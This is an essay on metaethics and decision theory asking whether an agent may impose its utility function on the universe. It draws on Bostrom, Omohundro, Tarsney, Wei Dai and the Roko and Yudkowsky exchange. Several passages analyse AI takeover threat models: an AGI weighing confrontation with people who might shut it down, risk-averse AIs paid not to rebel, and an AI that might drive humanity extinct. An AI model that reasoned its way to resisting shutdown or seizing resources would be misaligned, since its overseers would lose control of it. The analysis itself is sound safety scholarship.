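# Is it unreasonable to impose one's own utility function on the universe?

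## The question and the terms it is asked in

Whether it is unreasonable to impose one's own utility function on the universe is a question in metaethics and decision theory. It concerns what an agent whose values extend well beyond its own life may do if its power extends as far. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, group or machine. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number.

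Suppose an agent can decide what happens to every galaxy within its reach, and it wants to fill them with people living long and happy lives. A critic who would rather leave the galaxies dark and quiet asks what entitles the agent to impose its values, which the critic considers arbitrary because the agent might have had any of a great many others. The agent replies that its values are special, and that acting on them at whatever scale it can is what an agent with those values does.

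The case is far-fetched, but people use it seriously. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an agent that resolves the contradictions in its wishes, becomes dictator of the accessible universe and arranges all the matter and energy to suit itself. He asks whether any human could safely hold that power, judged by any other human's values. One of his examples is close to the agent and critic above. It compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two camps have the same kind of brain, similar habits of thought and even the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power one would pursue universal bliss and the other nothingness. Carlsmith is wary of dwelling on such comparisons, and he thinks a great many humans would use that power far better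 than his picture might suggest.

Moral philosophers have argued over the underlying issue at least since the nineteenth century, when Henry Sidgwick asked whether reason obliges a person to weigh everyone's good equally with their own. Since 2008 a second debate has run on blogs and internet forums, mostly among people thinking about artificial minds. One of its examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters, imagined people who care only that heaps of pebbles have the correct size. People in the two debates use most of the same arguments but few of the same terms.

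### What a utility function is

The precise notion comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They began with an agent's preferences between options, where an option can be a lottery that yields one outcome or another with known probabilities. They then laid four conditions on those preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
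- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two options, at the same probability, does not reverse its preference between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

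The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how utilities are assigned. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how strongly she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set *u*(Amsterdam) = 0 and *u*(Cardiff) = 1, then the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. We can use these numbers to predict her other choices. A lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff is worth only 0.6, so she will choose Bangkok instead.

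The same method works if we replace the three cities with three fates for the galaxies (left dark, half settled, or full of life). Suppose an agent would give up a guarantee of half-settled galaxies for any gamble with more than a 3/4 chance of full ones and dark ones otherwise. That agent has the same utility function as the traveller, applied to the fates of galaxies instead of cities.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Scores of 1, 4 and 5 describe the traveller just as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. We therefore cannot compare two agents' numbers without a further assumption. The same scores could fit a traveller who loves Cardiff and one who merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. So the agent with plans for the galaxies cannot use the size of its utilities to show that its wishes outweigh the critic's.

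An agent can have preferences about a galaxy it will never see. As Peter de Blanc (2009) explains in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, an agent imagines various futures and can score them by any feature it likes: its own pleasure, the number of people alive, or how many of those people have ice cream cones. A familiar argument holds that an agent choosing between futures can consult only its own mind, so it must really be choosing between experiences it expects to have. De Blanc points out that this confuses the mind doing the calculating with the future mind included in the calculation.

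A reader of de Blanc's essay supplied a good test. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose between two pills. One will cure him but leave you convinced for the rest of your life that he is dead. The other will let him die but leave you convinced that he is alive and well on another planet, with pleasant hallucinated conversations from time to time. Most people would presumably choose the cure, because they want their friend to live, not just to believe that he does. His life is a terminal value for them, something an agent wants for its own sake, while they want the pill only as a means of saving him.

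A utility function represents such wants but does not justify them. The reference entry *utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns chocolate ice cream 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. The agent wants chocolate, not utility itself, and the 8 records how strongly it wants chocolate relative to its other wants. Nothing in the theory favours chocolate, and someone with the opposite taste could also satisfy all four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. An agent who says "This maximizes my expected utility" is therefore reporting a preference, not giving the justification the critic asked for.

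The phrase "one's own utility function" is also an idealization when applied to human beings. A contributor to the forum discussion *Against utility functions* complains that the 1944 theorem relies on assumptions that real agents constantly violate, such as knowing probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision. People's preferences have gaps and conflicts, and there may be several ways to resolve them. The dispute is clearest for an imagined agent that has already resolved its own.

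### Cleverness and goals

A common example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent of this kind that is capable and well informed and whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. The example is meant to counter the hope that any agent intelligent enough to control galaxies would therefore want something worthwhile.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against that hope in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" is that a mind could pair almost any degree of intelligence, high or low, with almost any final goal (his term for a terminal value). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to have very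 complicated motives, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is a fairly modest claim about what is possible. It leaves open how often any particular pairing would occur and how hard it would be to build, and it does not imply that paperclips are as good a thing to want as any other. But if Bostrom is right, the agent in the opening case cannot cite its own intelligence as evidence that its values are good.

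### "Arbitrary" and "special"

Much of the quarrel depends on the word "arbitrary", which covers at least three different complaints.

A value is *accidental in origin* if a different history would have given the agent different values. Human tastes are an example. The writer Richard Carrier attributes our ideas of what is attractive, delicious or fun largely to accidents of evolution, and says that if he were a jellyfish he would admire a healthy gleam of slime in a mate.

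A value is *unsupported by reasons* if nobody can say anything in its favour that does not already assume it. Bostrom quotes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares in the ordinary way about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he always chooses agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He can give no reason for this indifference, which is just a fact about him.

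A value is *interchangeable* if the agent itself has no reason to prefer it to another. For example, someone who wants to devote herself to an instrument might be equally drawn to the cello and the viola, and toss a coin to decide. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have lost nothing by her own standards.

The complaint about interchangeability does not follow from the complaint about origins. In the comments on *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader quotes the opinion that fear and hatred of outsiders is an evolved value which most people present would gladly lose, then asks whether special care for family, friends and lovers should go as well. Both attitudes plausibly have the same sort of accidental origin, but plenty of people would drop the hatred and keep the love, so the two are not interchangeable to them.

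"Special" is ambiguous too. A value is *special by the agent's own standard* if the agent, judging by its current values, ranks it above rival values. Paperclips are special to the paperclip maximizer in this sense, as nearly every terminal value is to the agent that holds it. A value is *special by a common standard* if it ranks above its rivals by a test that every rational agent must accept. An uncontroversial example is hard to find, but the aim of reducing suffering would qualify if someone proved that any rational agent, whatever it started out wanting, must count suffering as bad. Carrier raises a similar question when he wonders whether some values would be correct to adopt in every possible universe.

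When the critic calls the agent's love of crowded galaxies arbitrary, the critic means that a different history would have produced a different love. When the agent answers that the value is special, it means that dark galaxies are a waste by everything it cares about. Both are right, and their claims do not conflict. For the two to disagree, the critic needs a further premise, perhaps that only a value special by a common standard may decide what happens to everyone else. The agent can then try to meet that standard or deny that it has to, but it cannot prove that its values meet the standard by pointing out that they are special to it.

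Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is any common standard to meet. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone values, and anti-realism denies this. If realism is correct, it might be a fact that full galaxies are better than dark ones, in which case the paperclip maximizer would be missing something. It might also be a fact that no single agent may settle the matter alone, so realism wouldn't necessarily justify imposing one's own values. On an anti-realist view, any ranking of values has to start from values that somebody already has. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, says that a false belief leads to failed predictions, whereas a choice of utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom". Consistency rules out some utility functions but still allows an enormous number.

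Moral realism, if true, would not guarantee that an agent behaves well. Bostrom supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and even that anyone who fully grasped them would be motivated by them. An agent could still plan flawlessly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Realism therefore bears on whether the agent is making a moral mistake, but much less on whether a capable agent would notice the mistake.

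### "Irrational" and "unreasonable"

In the sense that matters to this dispute, an agent is *irrational* if it fails by its own aims. Decision theorists illustrate this failure with the "money pump". Suppose a traveller likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, yet strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she holds a ticket to Amsterdam, she will swap it for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay a dollar to swap back to Amsterdam. She ends up with her original ticket and a dollar less, having agreed to every swap.

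An agent that fills the galaxies according to a consistent plan makes no error of this kind, and neither does the paperclip maximizer. Some philosophers use "irrational" more broadly. Parfit thought the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays was irrational even if he never contradicts himself. A critic who shares this broader notion could try to apply it to the agent, but would then have to explain which values are irrational, which returns to the old argument about a common standard.

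An agent is *unreasonable* if it fails to do what it owes others, or acts in ways it cannot justify to them. A man who practises the trumpet at three in the morning, loves it, and does not care what the neighbours think is unreasonable, even if he pursues his aims efficiently. Conversely, a generous person can be reasonable and still make plans that defeat one another.

The critic in the opening case is best understood as making this second charge. Showing that the agent's plan overrides somebody's wishes is not enough to establish it, since almost any policy does that. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, defends utilitarians for denying that anyone could reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that goes against them. It quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anyone in favour of taxing high incomes to help people in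 need already accepts imposing a cost on one person for another's benefit. This comparison gives the agent only limited support, because a taxpayer in a democracy can vote, complain and see the policy reversed, while people who live under an agent that has settled the use of every galaxy may have no such recourse.

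## When a preference becomes an ambition for the whole universe

There is a serious argument behind the agent's defence in the opening case, but the short version people sometimes give, "that's simply what agents do", is false.

Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals take physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually make a better outcome possible. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore try to get more of them, even if it doesn't want them for their own sake. Even an agent that only wants to prove theorems could prove more of them with a second planet full of computers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that an agent pursuing a harmless goal may do great harm as a side effect.

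In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests mathematically whether most agents would seek power. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and ends at one of a fixed set of outcomes. To represent our ignorance of what the agent wants, he draws its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other. He finds some truth in the idea that most such agents would seek power, but often we can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. If one door leads to outcomes A and B and another leads to C and D, the better door depends on which outcomes the agent prefers. The comparison gets easier as power approaches the absolute, because an agent that can pick any outcome can pick its favourite.

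Near-absolute power is exactly what the agent in the opening case has, so Tarsney's result gives it some support. But the result is about power as a means. An agent whose favourite outcome is a quiet life in a small house could have absolute power and would still choose the small house. For an agent to want to shape the whole universe by its values, four things must be true of it:

- Its values concern distant places and times.
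- More of what it values is always better.
- The extra amount is worth the cost and risk of reaching for it.
- Nothing in its values forbids the attempt.

A perfectly rational agent can fail any of these.

### Caring about what is far away

An agent can care about things it will never see, but it doesn't have to. An agent that cares only about its own pleasure has no reason to care about a distant galaxy unless it can get pleasure from it.

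How far a preference extends in time matters as much as how far it extends in space. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an artificial agent deciding whether to confront people who might shut it down. Confrontation brings an immediate loss but protects the agent's later rewards. The agent gains from it only if it gives enough weight to the future and the loss is small enough compared with the risk of shutdown. A short-sighted agent avoids confrontation even when that risk is considerable.

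Even a slight preference for sooner rewards can make distant galaxies nearly worthless to an agent. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If an agent discounts the future by just 0.01% a year, then by the time anything it sends could arrive, the discount will have multiplied the value of the result by about e^(−250), or roughly 10^(−109). The agent would value all of Andromeda less than one extra atom today.

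However, people with local values may still act far away. Someone who cares only about their home town might want a distant fortress to protect it. They would extend their reach only as far as it helped the town, and would not mind what anyone did with the rest of the universe.

### One galaxy or a chance of a thousand

Now suppose two agents do care about distant galaxies and want as many as possible. Each can keep one galaxy for certain, or take a 1% chance of 1,000 galaxies and a 99% chance of none.

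For one agent, utility equals the number of galaxies, *N*. Keeping one galaxy is worth 1, and a 1% chance of 1,000 galaxies, with none otherwise, is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so this agent gambles. The other agent's utility is 1 − e^(−*N*), where e is about 2.718. This function rises quickly and then levels off toward 1 without reaching it. It is 0.63 for one galaxy, 0.86 for two and 0.95 for three. The gamble is worth only about 0.01 to this agent, so it keeps its one galaxy, which is worth 0.63.

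This agent's utility never exceeds 1, however many galaxies it has, so it would risk its galaxy only for a better than 63% chance of success, even if the prize were the entire universe. The agent with utility *N* would take the original gamble at any chance above 0.1%.

How fast the curve levels off also matters. The last row below uses a curve of the same shape, stretched out a thousandfold, and the agent goes back to gambling.

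| Utility of *N* galaxies | One for certain | 1% chance of 1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 1 | 10 | gamble |
| 1 − e^(−*N*) | 0.63 | 0.01 | keep one |
| 1 − e^(−0.001*N*) | 0.0010 | 0.0063 | gamble |

The agent that stays at home is not irrational. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) observes that an agent maximizing a function from this family meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It is as much an agent as the conqueror is, so being an agent doesn't by itself lead to conquest.

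*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which is about giving AI models this sort of caution, describes an agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.01*x*) for *x* dollars. Offered even odds of $100 or nothing, the agent would gamble rather than take a sure $37, but would take a sure $39 instead of gambling. At higher stakes the same function gives stranger results. Forethought calculates that the agent would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. Forethought admits that this looks a little silly, but wants AI companies to train for something like it, because people could then pay a badly motivated AI a small wage not to rebel. It also thinks risk aversion plausibly explains much of why humans so rarely try to take over the world.

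An agent that wants to impose its goals on the universe therefore needs good odds of success as well as ambition. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes this point about AI systems that might win a fight with humanity but can't be confident of it. Lowering such a system's chance of winning makes it less likely to succeed if it attacks, and also gives it less reason to attack. In a later abstract, Shulman argues that agents with very different goals will tend to be averse to risking their resources, with a narrow class of exceptions.

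But the agent is contented with one galaxy only when getting more is risky or takes a lot of resources. Its utility still rises with every galaxy, so it would accept the other 999 if someone gave them to it. Forethought accepts that its proposal would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win. Even an agent whose utility stopped rising after one galaxy might want a spare. If it had a 1% chance of losing its galaxy, a second one with an independent 1% risk would cut the chance of ending up with none to 1 in 10,000.

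The curve flattens for gains but gets steeper and steeper for losses. If we count a galaxy full of misery as −1, ten of them have a utility of 1 − e^(10), or about −22,000. An agent with this utility function may do very little to create paradise but almost anything to prevent hell. Forethought gives the example of a risk-averse AI that values only human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. Forethought mostly expects such AIs to prefer precautions that take fewer resources, since softening a catastrophe is worth nearly as much to them as preventing it. It still advises against giving an AI this much risk aversion if its only goal is to maximize welfare.

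### The values that keep growing

Most people want many things, some much easier to satisfy than others. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai (2010) asks what happens to these wants when the person who has them becomes extremely powerful.

He starts with an alien that has all the values of a typical human plus one more. It wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to do nothing except feel pleasure, and it cares about this far more than about all its other values combined. As long as the project is impossible, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent machine, the future will be rather simple, even though the alien's values were more complicated than ours.

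Wei Dai suspects that humans may be in a milder version of this position. A person can enjoy only so many dinners and keep up with only so many friends, and a galaxy's worth of resources wouldn't raise either limit much, but the wish for more happy people to exist has no such limit. If more resources keep helping to satisfy only a few human values, those few will largely determine what a very powerful human does.

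Suppose a woman's utility is the sum of the two functions from the galaxy gamble, 100 × (1 − e^(−*N*)) + *N*, where *N* is the number of galaxies. The exponential part covers her friendships and comforts, and the linear part covers her concern for the number of happy people. With one galaxy she has about 64 points, 63 of them from friendships and comforts. She declines a 1% chance of 1,000 galaxies because its expected utility is only 11. If the prize is 10,000 galaxies, the expected utility is 101, so she accepts. Her choice now depends on a concern that supplied less than 2% of her utility with one galaxy, and anyone who had watched her decline smaller gambles might have thought she had no such ambition.

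This assumes that her values add up, and Wei Dai notes that they might not. If happy people are worth nothing to her in a universe without friendship, for example, then the values multiply, and an agent that pursued only the number of happy people could leave her with zero value. He also says he is uncertain whether human values are like this, and offers the whole idea as a possibility worth investigating.

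If an agent's utility keeps growing with the number of galaxies it controls, a large enough gain can also outweigh a sincere objection to conquest. Suppose the agent with utility *N* would have to seize the 1,000 galaxies from the people living there, and it considers the attempt itself as bad as losing 20 galaxies. The gamble is now worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent leaves them alone. With 10,000 galaxies at stake, the gamble is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and the agent attacks. To forbid conquest at every scale, the penalty would have to grow with the gain, or the agent would have to refuse to weigh conquest against any gain. The aligned agent in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* is close to this. It loses so much utility by confronting human beings that it would rather let them switch it off by mistake. An agent whose values include respect for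 others might be built this way too.

### Why an ambitious agent need not make everything the same

The paperclip maximizer has made universe-wide goals seem tedious. *Wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) makes a more general version of this complaint. It defines a "wrapper-mind" as an agent that uses all its intelligence to pursue one unchanging goal. Such an agent would tend to push everything it can control to an extreme, and two sets of values that match in ordinary cases usually differ in extreme ones. So even if you shared most of a wrapper-mind's values, it would probably sacrifice anything you cared about that it didn't.

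Charlie Steiner, replying to nostalgebraist, points out that if you want a changing world, you can write change into the goal. Even a paperclip maximizer's goal allows the paperclips to orbit one another. A utility function can score entire histories of the universe, and it can give a huge number of them the same score. For example, it could give 1 to every history in which people run their own lives and nobody commits an atrocity, and 0 to every other history. The histories that score 1 could include monasteries, noisy cities, families that emigrate, families that stay put, and grandchildren who reject everything their grandparents believed. The agent has no reason to steer people toward any particular one of these histories. It maximizes its utility by intervening only when someone is about to commit an atrocity or stop others from running their own lives.

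This answers the charge of uniformity, but a tiny change to the utility function can remove the tolerance. If the function adds a billionth of a point for each person who shares the agent's favourite theory of music, the agent is no longer indifferent between the permitted histories. With unlimited power, it has a reason to fill the universe with people who hold that theory. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post replies that anyone who knew how to make an AI reliably reject nightmare outcomes would also know how to give a wrapper-mind an acceptable goal. That may be right, but someone would still have to write the goal correctly.

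Even a tolerant agent imposes its values on somebody. A critic who wants the galaxies left dark and quiet would lose in every history the agent permits, except perhaps those in which everyone freely decides to leave them that way.

### Whether real agents have fixed goals for the whole world

nostalgebraist doubts that real minds start with a fixed utility function, as the agents discussed so far do, and offers human beings as a counterexample. Someone might love spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and the theory of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, at thirty. Nobody thinks the adult has betrayed the child's terminal value. nostalgebraist argues that our values are about the same world as our beliefs, so we have to be able to revise our values as we learn more about that world.

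Other writers extend the doubt to learning agents in general. One contributor, answering nostalgebraist's earlier post *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* (AGIs are artificial agents with general abilities), expects such agents to have a range of possible values. Different values would guide them in different situations, and the whole range would shift over time. A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* thinks people act less like maximizers than like creatures that satisfy one appetite after another and stop when they have had enough.

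*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that even a perfectly coherent agent doesn't need a utility function over whole worlds. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. To score a whole world, a program would have to search its days for one on which the agent pressed the button. If the days go on forever and the agent never presses it, the search never ends, so no program can compute this utility function. But the agent can still estimate the chance that it will ever press the button, and update that estimate each day. The essay's version of decision theory comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In it, an agent assigns values to events it can think about, and never has to describe a world completely. The value of an event must equal the average value of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities.

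A reviewer in the comments complains that the essay never explains how the agent would describe these events or revise the values it assigns to them, and doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. In any case, the argument does little to prevent ambition. An agent that values the event "Andromeda is full of life" above the event "Andromeda is empty" already has enough reason to try to fill the galaxy with life.

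The usual reply to these doubts is that agents without a fixed goal will tend to acquire one when they reflect. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. An answer to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* gives the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, and if one keeps turning a switch on while the other keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Once she is able to, human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two could agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both may prefer to an endless fight. Another answer adds that an agent can have very large effects only if its actions add up, and that an agent whose actions add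 up looks more like one with a single goal.

In the discussion under nostalgebraist's post, Vladimir Nesov takes a position between the two. He agrees that human values are not those of a wrapper-mind, but he expects that people, or machines much like them, would do well to build one eventually to manage the universe, because otherwise they would waste most of it.

Nostalgebraist has shown that an agent can be as intelligent as a human without having a fixed goal, but not whether it would stay that way if it could rewrite its own motives, which no human has been able to do. The story about Alice shows that an agent with conflicting goals can have good reason to reconcile them, but not that every agent will end up maximizing something. One of the answers mentions satisficers, agents that accept any result that is good enough, as a possible exception, since they could reflect on how they choose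 and keep choosing that way. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximization in his own model, but is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must fit it.

Whether an agent has a fixed goal doesn't determine how much of the universe it wants. Even if reflection gave every agent a fixed utility function, that function could still be 1 − e^(−*N*), and the agent could be content with one galaxy. Forethought looks for a reason why a thoughtful agent would abandon this kind of caution and doesn't find one. The best-known argument is that if the same gamble comes up many times, the wins and losses average out, so a cautious agent does better by always accepting. This works against many kinds of caution but not the exponential kind, because if such an agent would turn down each gamble separately, it would also turn down the whole series of independent gambles. And as another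 answer to nostalgebraist points out, a mind that kept changing its goals would still have a use for resources at nearly every stage, so it could want every galaxy.

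## The argument that the ambition is unreasonable because values are arbitrary

An agent can want every galaxy, satisfy every condition of decision theory, and still owe the critic an answer. The critic's argument is easiest to examine as something the agent might say to itself:

1. My values are one set among a great many that I could have had.
2. Nothing outside me selects my values as the right ones.
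3. A reason for letting my values rule the universe must not serve rival values equally well.
4. Every reason I can offer does serve rival values equally well.
5. So if I impose my values, I do it without a reason.

The critic only has to add to this that nobody should impose anything on others without a reason, and it follows that the ambition is unreasonable. Most people would accept that added premise.

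Step 1 is that the agent's values are accidental in origin, which is true of human values and presumably of most others. Step 2 is that they aren't special by any common standard. Some moral realists would reject that, but we can grant it, since otherwise we would have to settle whether realism is true before assessing the argument. Steps 3 and 4 then lead to the conclusion that no reasons support the values.

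The first problem is in step 4. Suppose the agent's reason for filling the galaxies is "These are my values." A rival who wants the galaxies dark could give the same reason. But if the agent's reason is "Billions of people would enjoy their lives," the rival needs a different one, such as "Nobody would suffer." The critic can fairly reply that these two reasons have the same form, and that the first will persuade only people who already care about happiness and the second only people who already care about suffering.

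But if step 4 means only that the rival has a matching reason, step 3 becomes hard to believe. Suppose two mothers are in the water beside a lifeboat with one free seat, and each wants it for her child, who will otherwise drown. Their reasons match, but it would be odd to tell either mother that she therefore has no reason to want the seat. We might tell her that her reason doesn't entitle her to push the other child away.

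The conclusion is also less damaging than it can sound, because the five steps don't imply that the agent should be indifferent between outcomes. If somebody swapped full galaxies for dark ones, the agent would lose almost everything it cares about. "Without a reason" would mean "it makes no difference which" only if the agent's values were interchangeable.

### The symmetry objection

Steps 3 and 4 contain the symmetry objection, which people often make by itself. The objection is that an agent with opposite values could defend its own ambition in the same words. A classical utilitarian who wants universal bliss could say, "My values are special, and acting on them at every scale is what an agent like me does." So could a negative utilitarian who wants nothingness, or the paperclip maximizer.

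The objection succeeds against this defence. If a bystander has to decide which of these three agents gets the galaxies, and all three make the same speech, the speech can't help her choose, so it doesn't justify any agent's claim to her. It may still accurately explain why each agent acts as it does, and none of the three has a plan that defeats its own aims. The symmetry is therefore some evidence that the agents are unreasonable, but no evidence that they are irrational.

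A more ambitious version of the critic's argument starts from the phrase "imposing my utility function". People who love children say they want children to be safe. Anyone who calls this wish part of "my utility function" is viewing it from outside, as one of many possible goals, including making paperclips or heaps of pebbles. From outside, no goal seems to have authority over the others. The critic concludes that people who see their own values this way have no grounds to enforce them.

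Something like this does happen to people. In a 2008 discussion of artificial minds on Yudkowsky's blog, a reader who drew on Buddhist meditation reported that people can see through their goals and stop being slaves to them. The reader also predicted that a conscious machine able to rewrite itself would notice that its goals were arbitrary and let them go.

But an agent that sees its goals as one set among many still needs a motive for dropping them. Omohundro observes that many changes to a system would be bad from the system's own perspective, and abandoning its goals would usually be one of them. A paperclip maximizer could read a complete list of possible goals and find no reason to switch, because it would judge each switch by how many paperclips would result.

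The outside view can therefore weaken an agent's ambition only if the agent already dislikes acting on arbitrary values. Many humans do, but that dislike is itself an arbitrary value, which is a problem for the critic.

### Roko's search for values that are not arbitrary

Yudkowsky made the best-known attempt to answer this argument in August 2008, during a series of essays on metaethics. He held that "right" refers to the sort of thing human beings care about, such as life and happiness, and that the Pebblesorters, imaginary beings who want heaps with a prime number of pebbles, are not trying to do what is right. He thought a galaxy of sorted pebbles would be boring, and insisted that humans really are better than Pebblesorters.

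Roko Mijic, writing as Roko, replied that the whole essay would work equally well with the Pebblesorters' notions in place of human ones. A Pebblesorter could write that music is pointless, that a galaxy of happy creatures with no heaps is a waste, and that Pebblesorters really are better than humans. Roko called this moral relativism.

He also imagined the two civilizations fighting a war for control of the galaxy. He argued that it would be no use to bring them to a negotiating table and explain that humans do what they ought to do while Pebblesorters do what they "p-ought" to do, their own equivalent. Both sides would still want to decide what happens to the same universe. Yudkowsky answered that agents can fight without disagreeing about anything. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and human beings often want something else, but this conflict isn't a disagreement about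 whether any claim is true. He noted that game theory deals with agents that have different goals without presuming that they disagree.

Yudkowsky seems right that the war need not involve a mistake about any fact. But the two armies still have only one galaxy, and they can't work out how to share it just by learning that they don't disagree.

Roko wanted a list of values that no one could match with a different list. He looked for them among the things that are useful for almost any purpose, which he called "universal instrumental values". An agent would have to pursue these first to achieve anything else. He proposed valuing for its own sake whatever a large majority of agents would want as a means.

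Omohundro had already predicted that most agents will try to get more resources, even if their goals are something else, but Roko was recommending that agents change their goals. He contrasted the resulting goals with the philosopher William Frankena's list of human goods, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge and beatitude. Frankena's list looks like something a thoughtful human would write, whereas the usefulness of energy doesn't seem to depend on anybody's taste.

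Richard Hollerith had a related idea, "goal system zero". Its two main aims were to make the process that carries out the agent's goals more secure and robust, and to improve the agent's model of reality, mostly through physics and cosmology. Hollerith expected the first aim to require vast computations and machines leaving Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. So an agent that had given up every distinctively human value might still spread through the universe, even though it would have little to do once it had.

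### "Invisible Frameworks"

In *Invisible Frameworks*, his reply to Roko of 22 August 2008, Yudkowsky first addressed the word "universal". He argued that for any button, there could be a mind whose utility function gives a higher value to not pressing it, so no action appeals to every possible mind. You might find a button that most minds would press, such as one that gives them free energy, but first you would have to decide how much weight each possible mind gets.

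Even with weights that favour no outcome, like those in Tarsney's model, it is often unclear which option gives an agent more power. Roko's rule might therefore recommend very little except getting as close to absolute power as possible.

Yudkowsky next objected that an agent that turns means into ends loses track of why it wanted the means. A car is useful for buying chocolate, going to dinner parties and making more cars, and nearly every intelligent agent needs to travel. Under Roko's rule, such an agent should therefore value travel for its own sake, and might end up driving around with no destination.

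Yudkowsky calls this double-counting. Suppose a bar of chocolate is worth 8 to an agent, and driving to the shop is a sure way to get one. The drive is worth 8 because of the chocolate. If the agent decides that driving is also worth 8 in itself, the trip is worth 16. Driving to a shop that it knows is shut is then worth 8, so the agent likes this as much as having the chocolate delivered.

Roko had suggested creativity as a universal instrumental value, but not driving. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had no fixed procedure for deciding which values qualified, and was still choosing the ones that appeal to humans.

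The essay's main argument is that Roko's question, "How many agents would do this?", is no more objective than questions based on other values. Once we fix the weights and decide what counts as the same action, it has one correct answer, whoever asks. But so does "Is 91 prime?", the kind of question that matters to a Pebblesorter, and so does "How much health is there in this region?" if we define health precisely. Roko's question differed in that he found the answer a compelling reason to change his values, and most possible agents would not. According to the summary on a later discussion page, *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, anyone who considers changing their morals does so by the standards they already have.

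Roko complained that Yudkowsky's test for objective morality was unfair. As Roko understood it, a moral theory would be objectively right only if every possible computer program agreed with it, and it is easy to write a program that always prints "I disagree". Roko had a point, because that program would also reject 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody doubts arithmetic as a result. A common standard only has to bind rational agents. But the paperclip maximizer meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality, and it has no reason to want energy except to make paperclips. Anyone who thinks rationality requires more than those conditions would have to explain why.

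After thinking it over for a long time, Roko accepted most of the criticism. He concluded that being moved by a value's universality is itself a preference, which an agent could in principle reject. He still thought he could probably rescue the idea of an objectively special set of values, but wondered who would care. He also said he had never wanted to put his theory into a powerful AI, and favoured giving such an AI the values people already have.

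Roko's retreat helps the critic in one way, because he looked for a value that could pass the test in step 3 and didn't find one. But the test also needs a defence. It requires that a reason not serve rival values equally well, and that requirement comes from somebody's values and isn't shared by the paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky thinks humans have an evolved instinct to expect that a valid argument will persuade anyone. A human with that instinct may hesitate before taking the galaxies, because they care about having a better justification than their rivals, but how long they hesitate will depend on what else they care about.

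### Why rivals do not want each other to have power

Treating power as a value everyone shares has a further problem. A commenter named Carl gave Roko the example of two agents, one that wants as much pleasure as possible and one that wants as much suffering as possible. Each would like agents of its own type to become more capable, but neither would welcome a general increase in capability if it helped the other side more. Roko replied that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. But agents can reach the same conclusion in isolation and still be in conflict, as when two children both want the last slice of cake.

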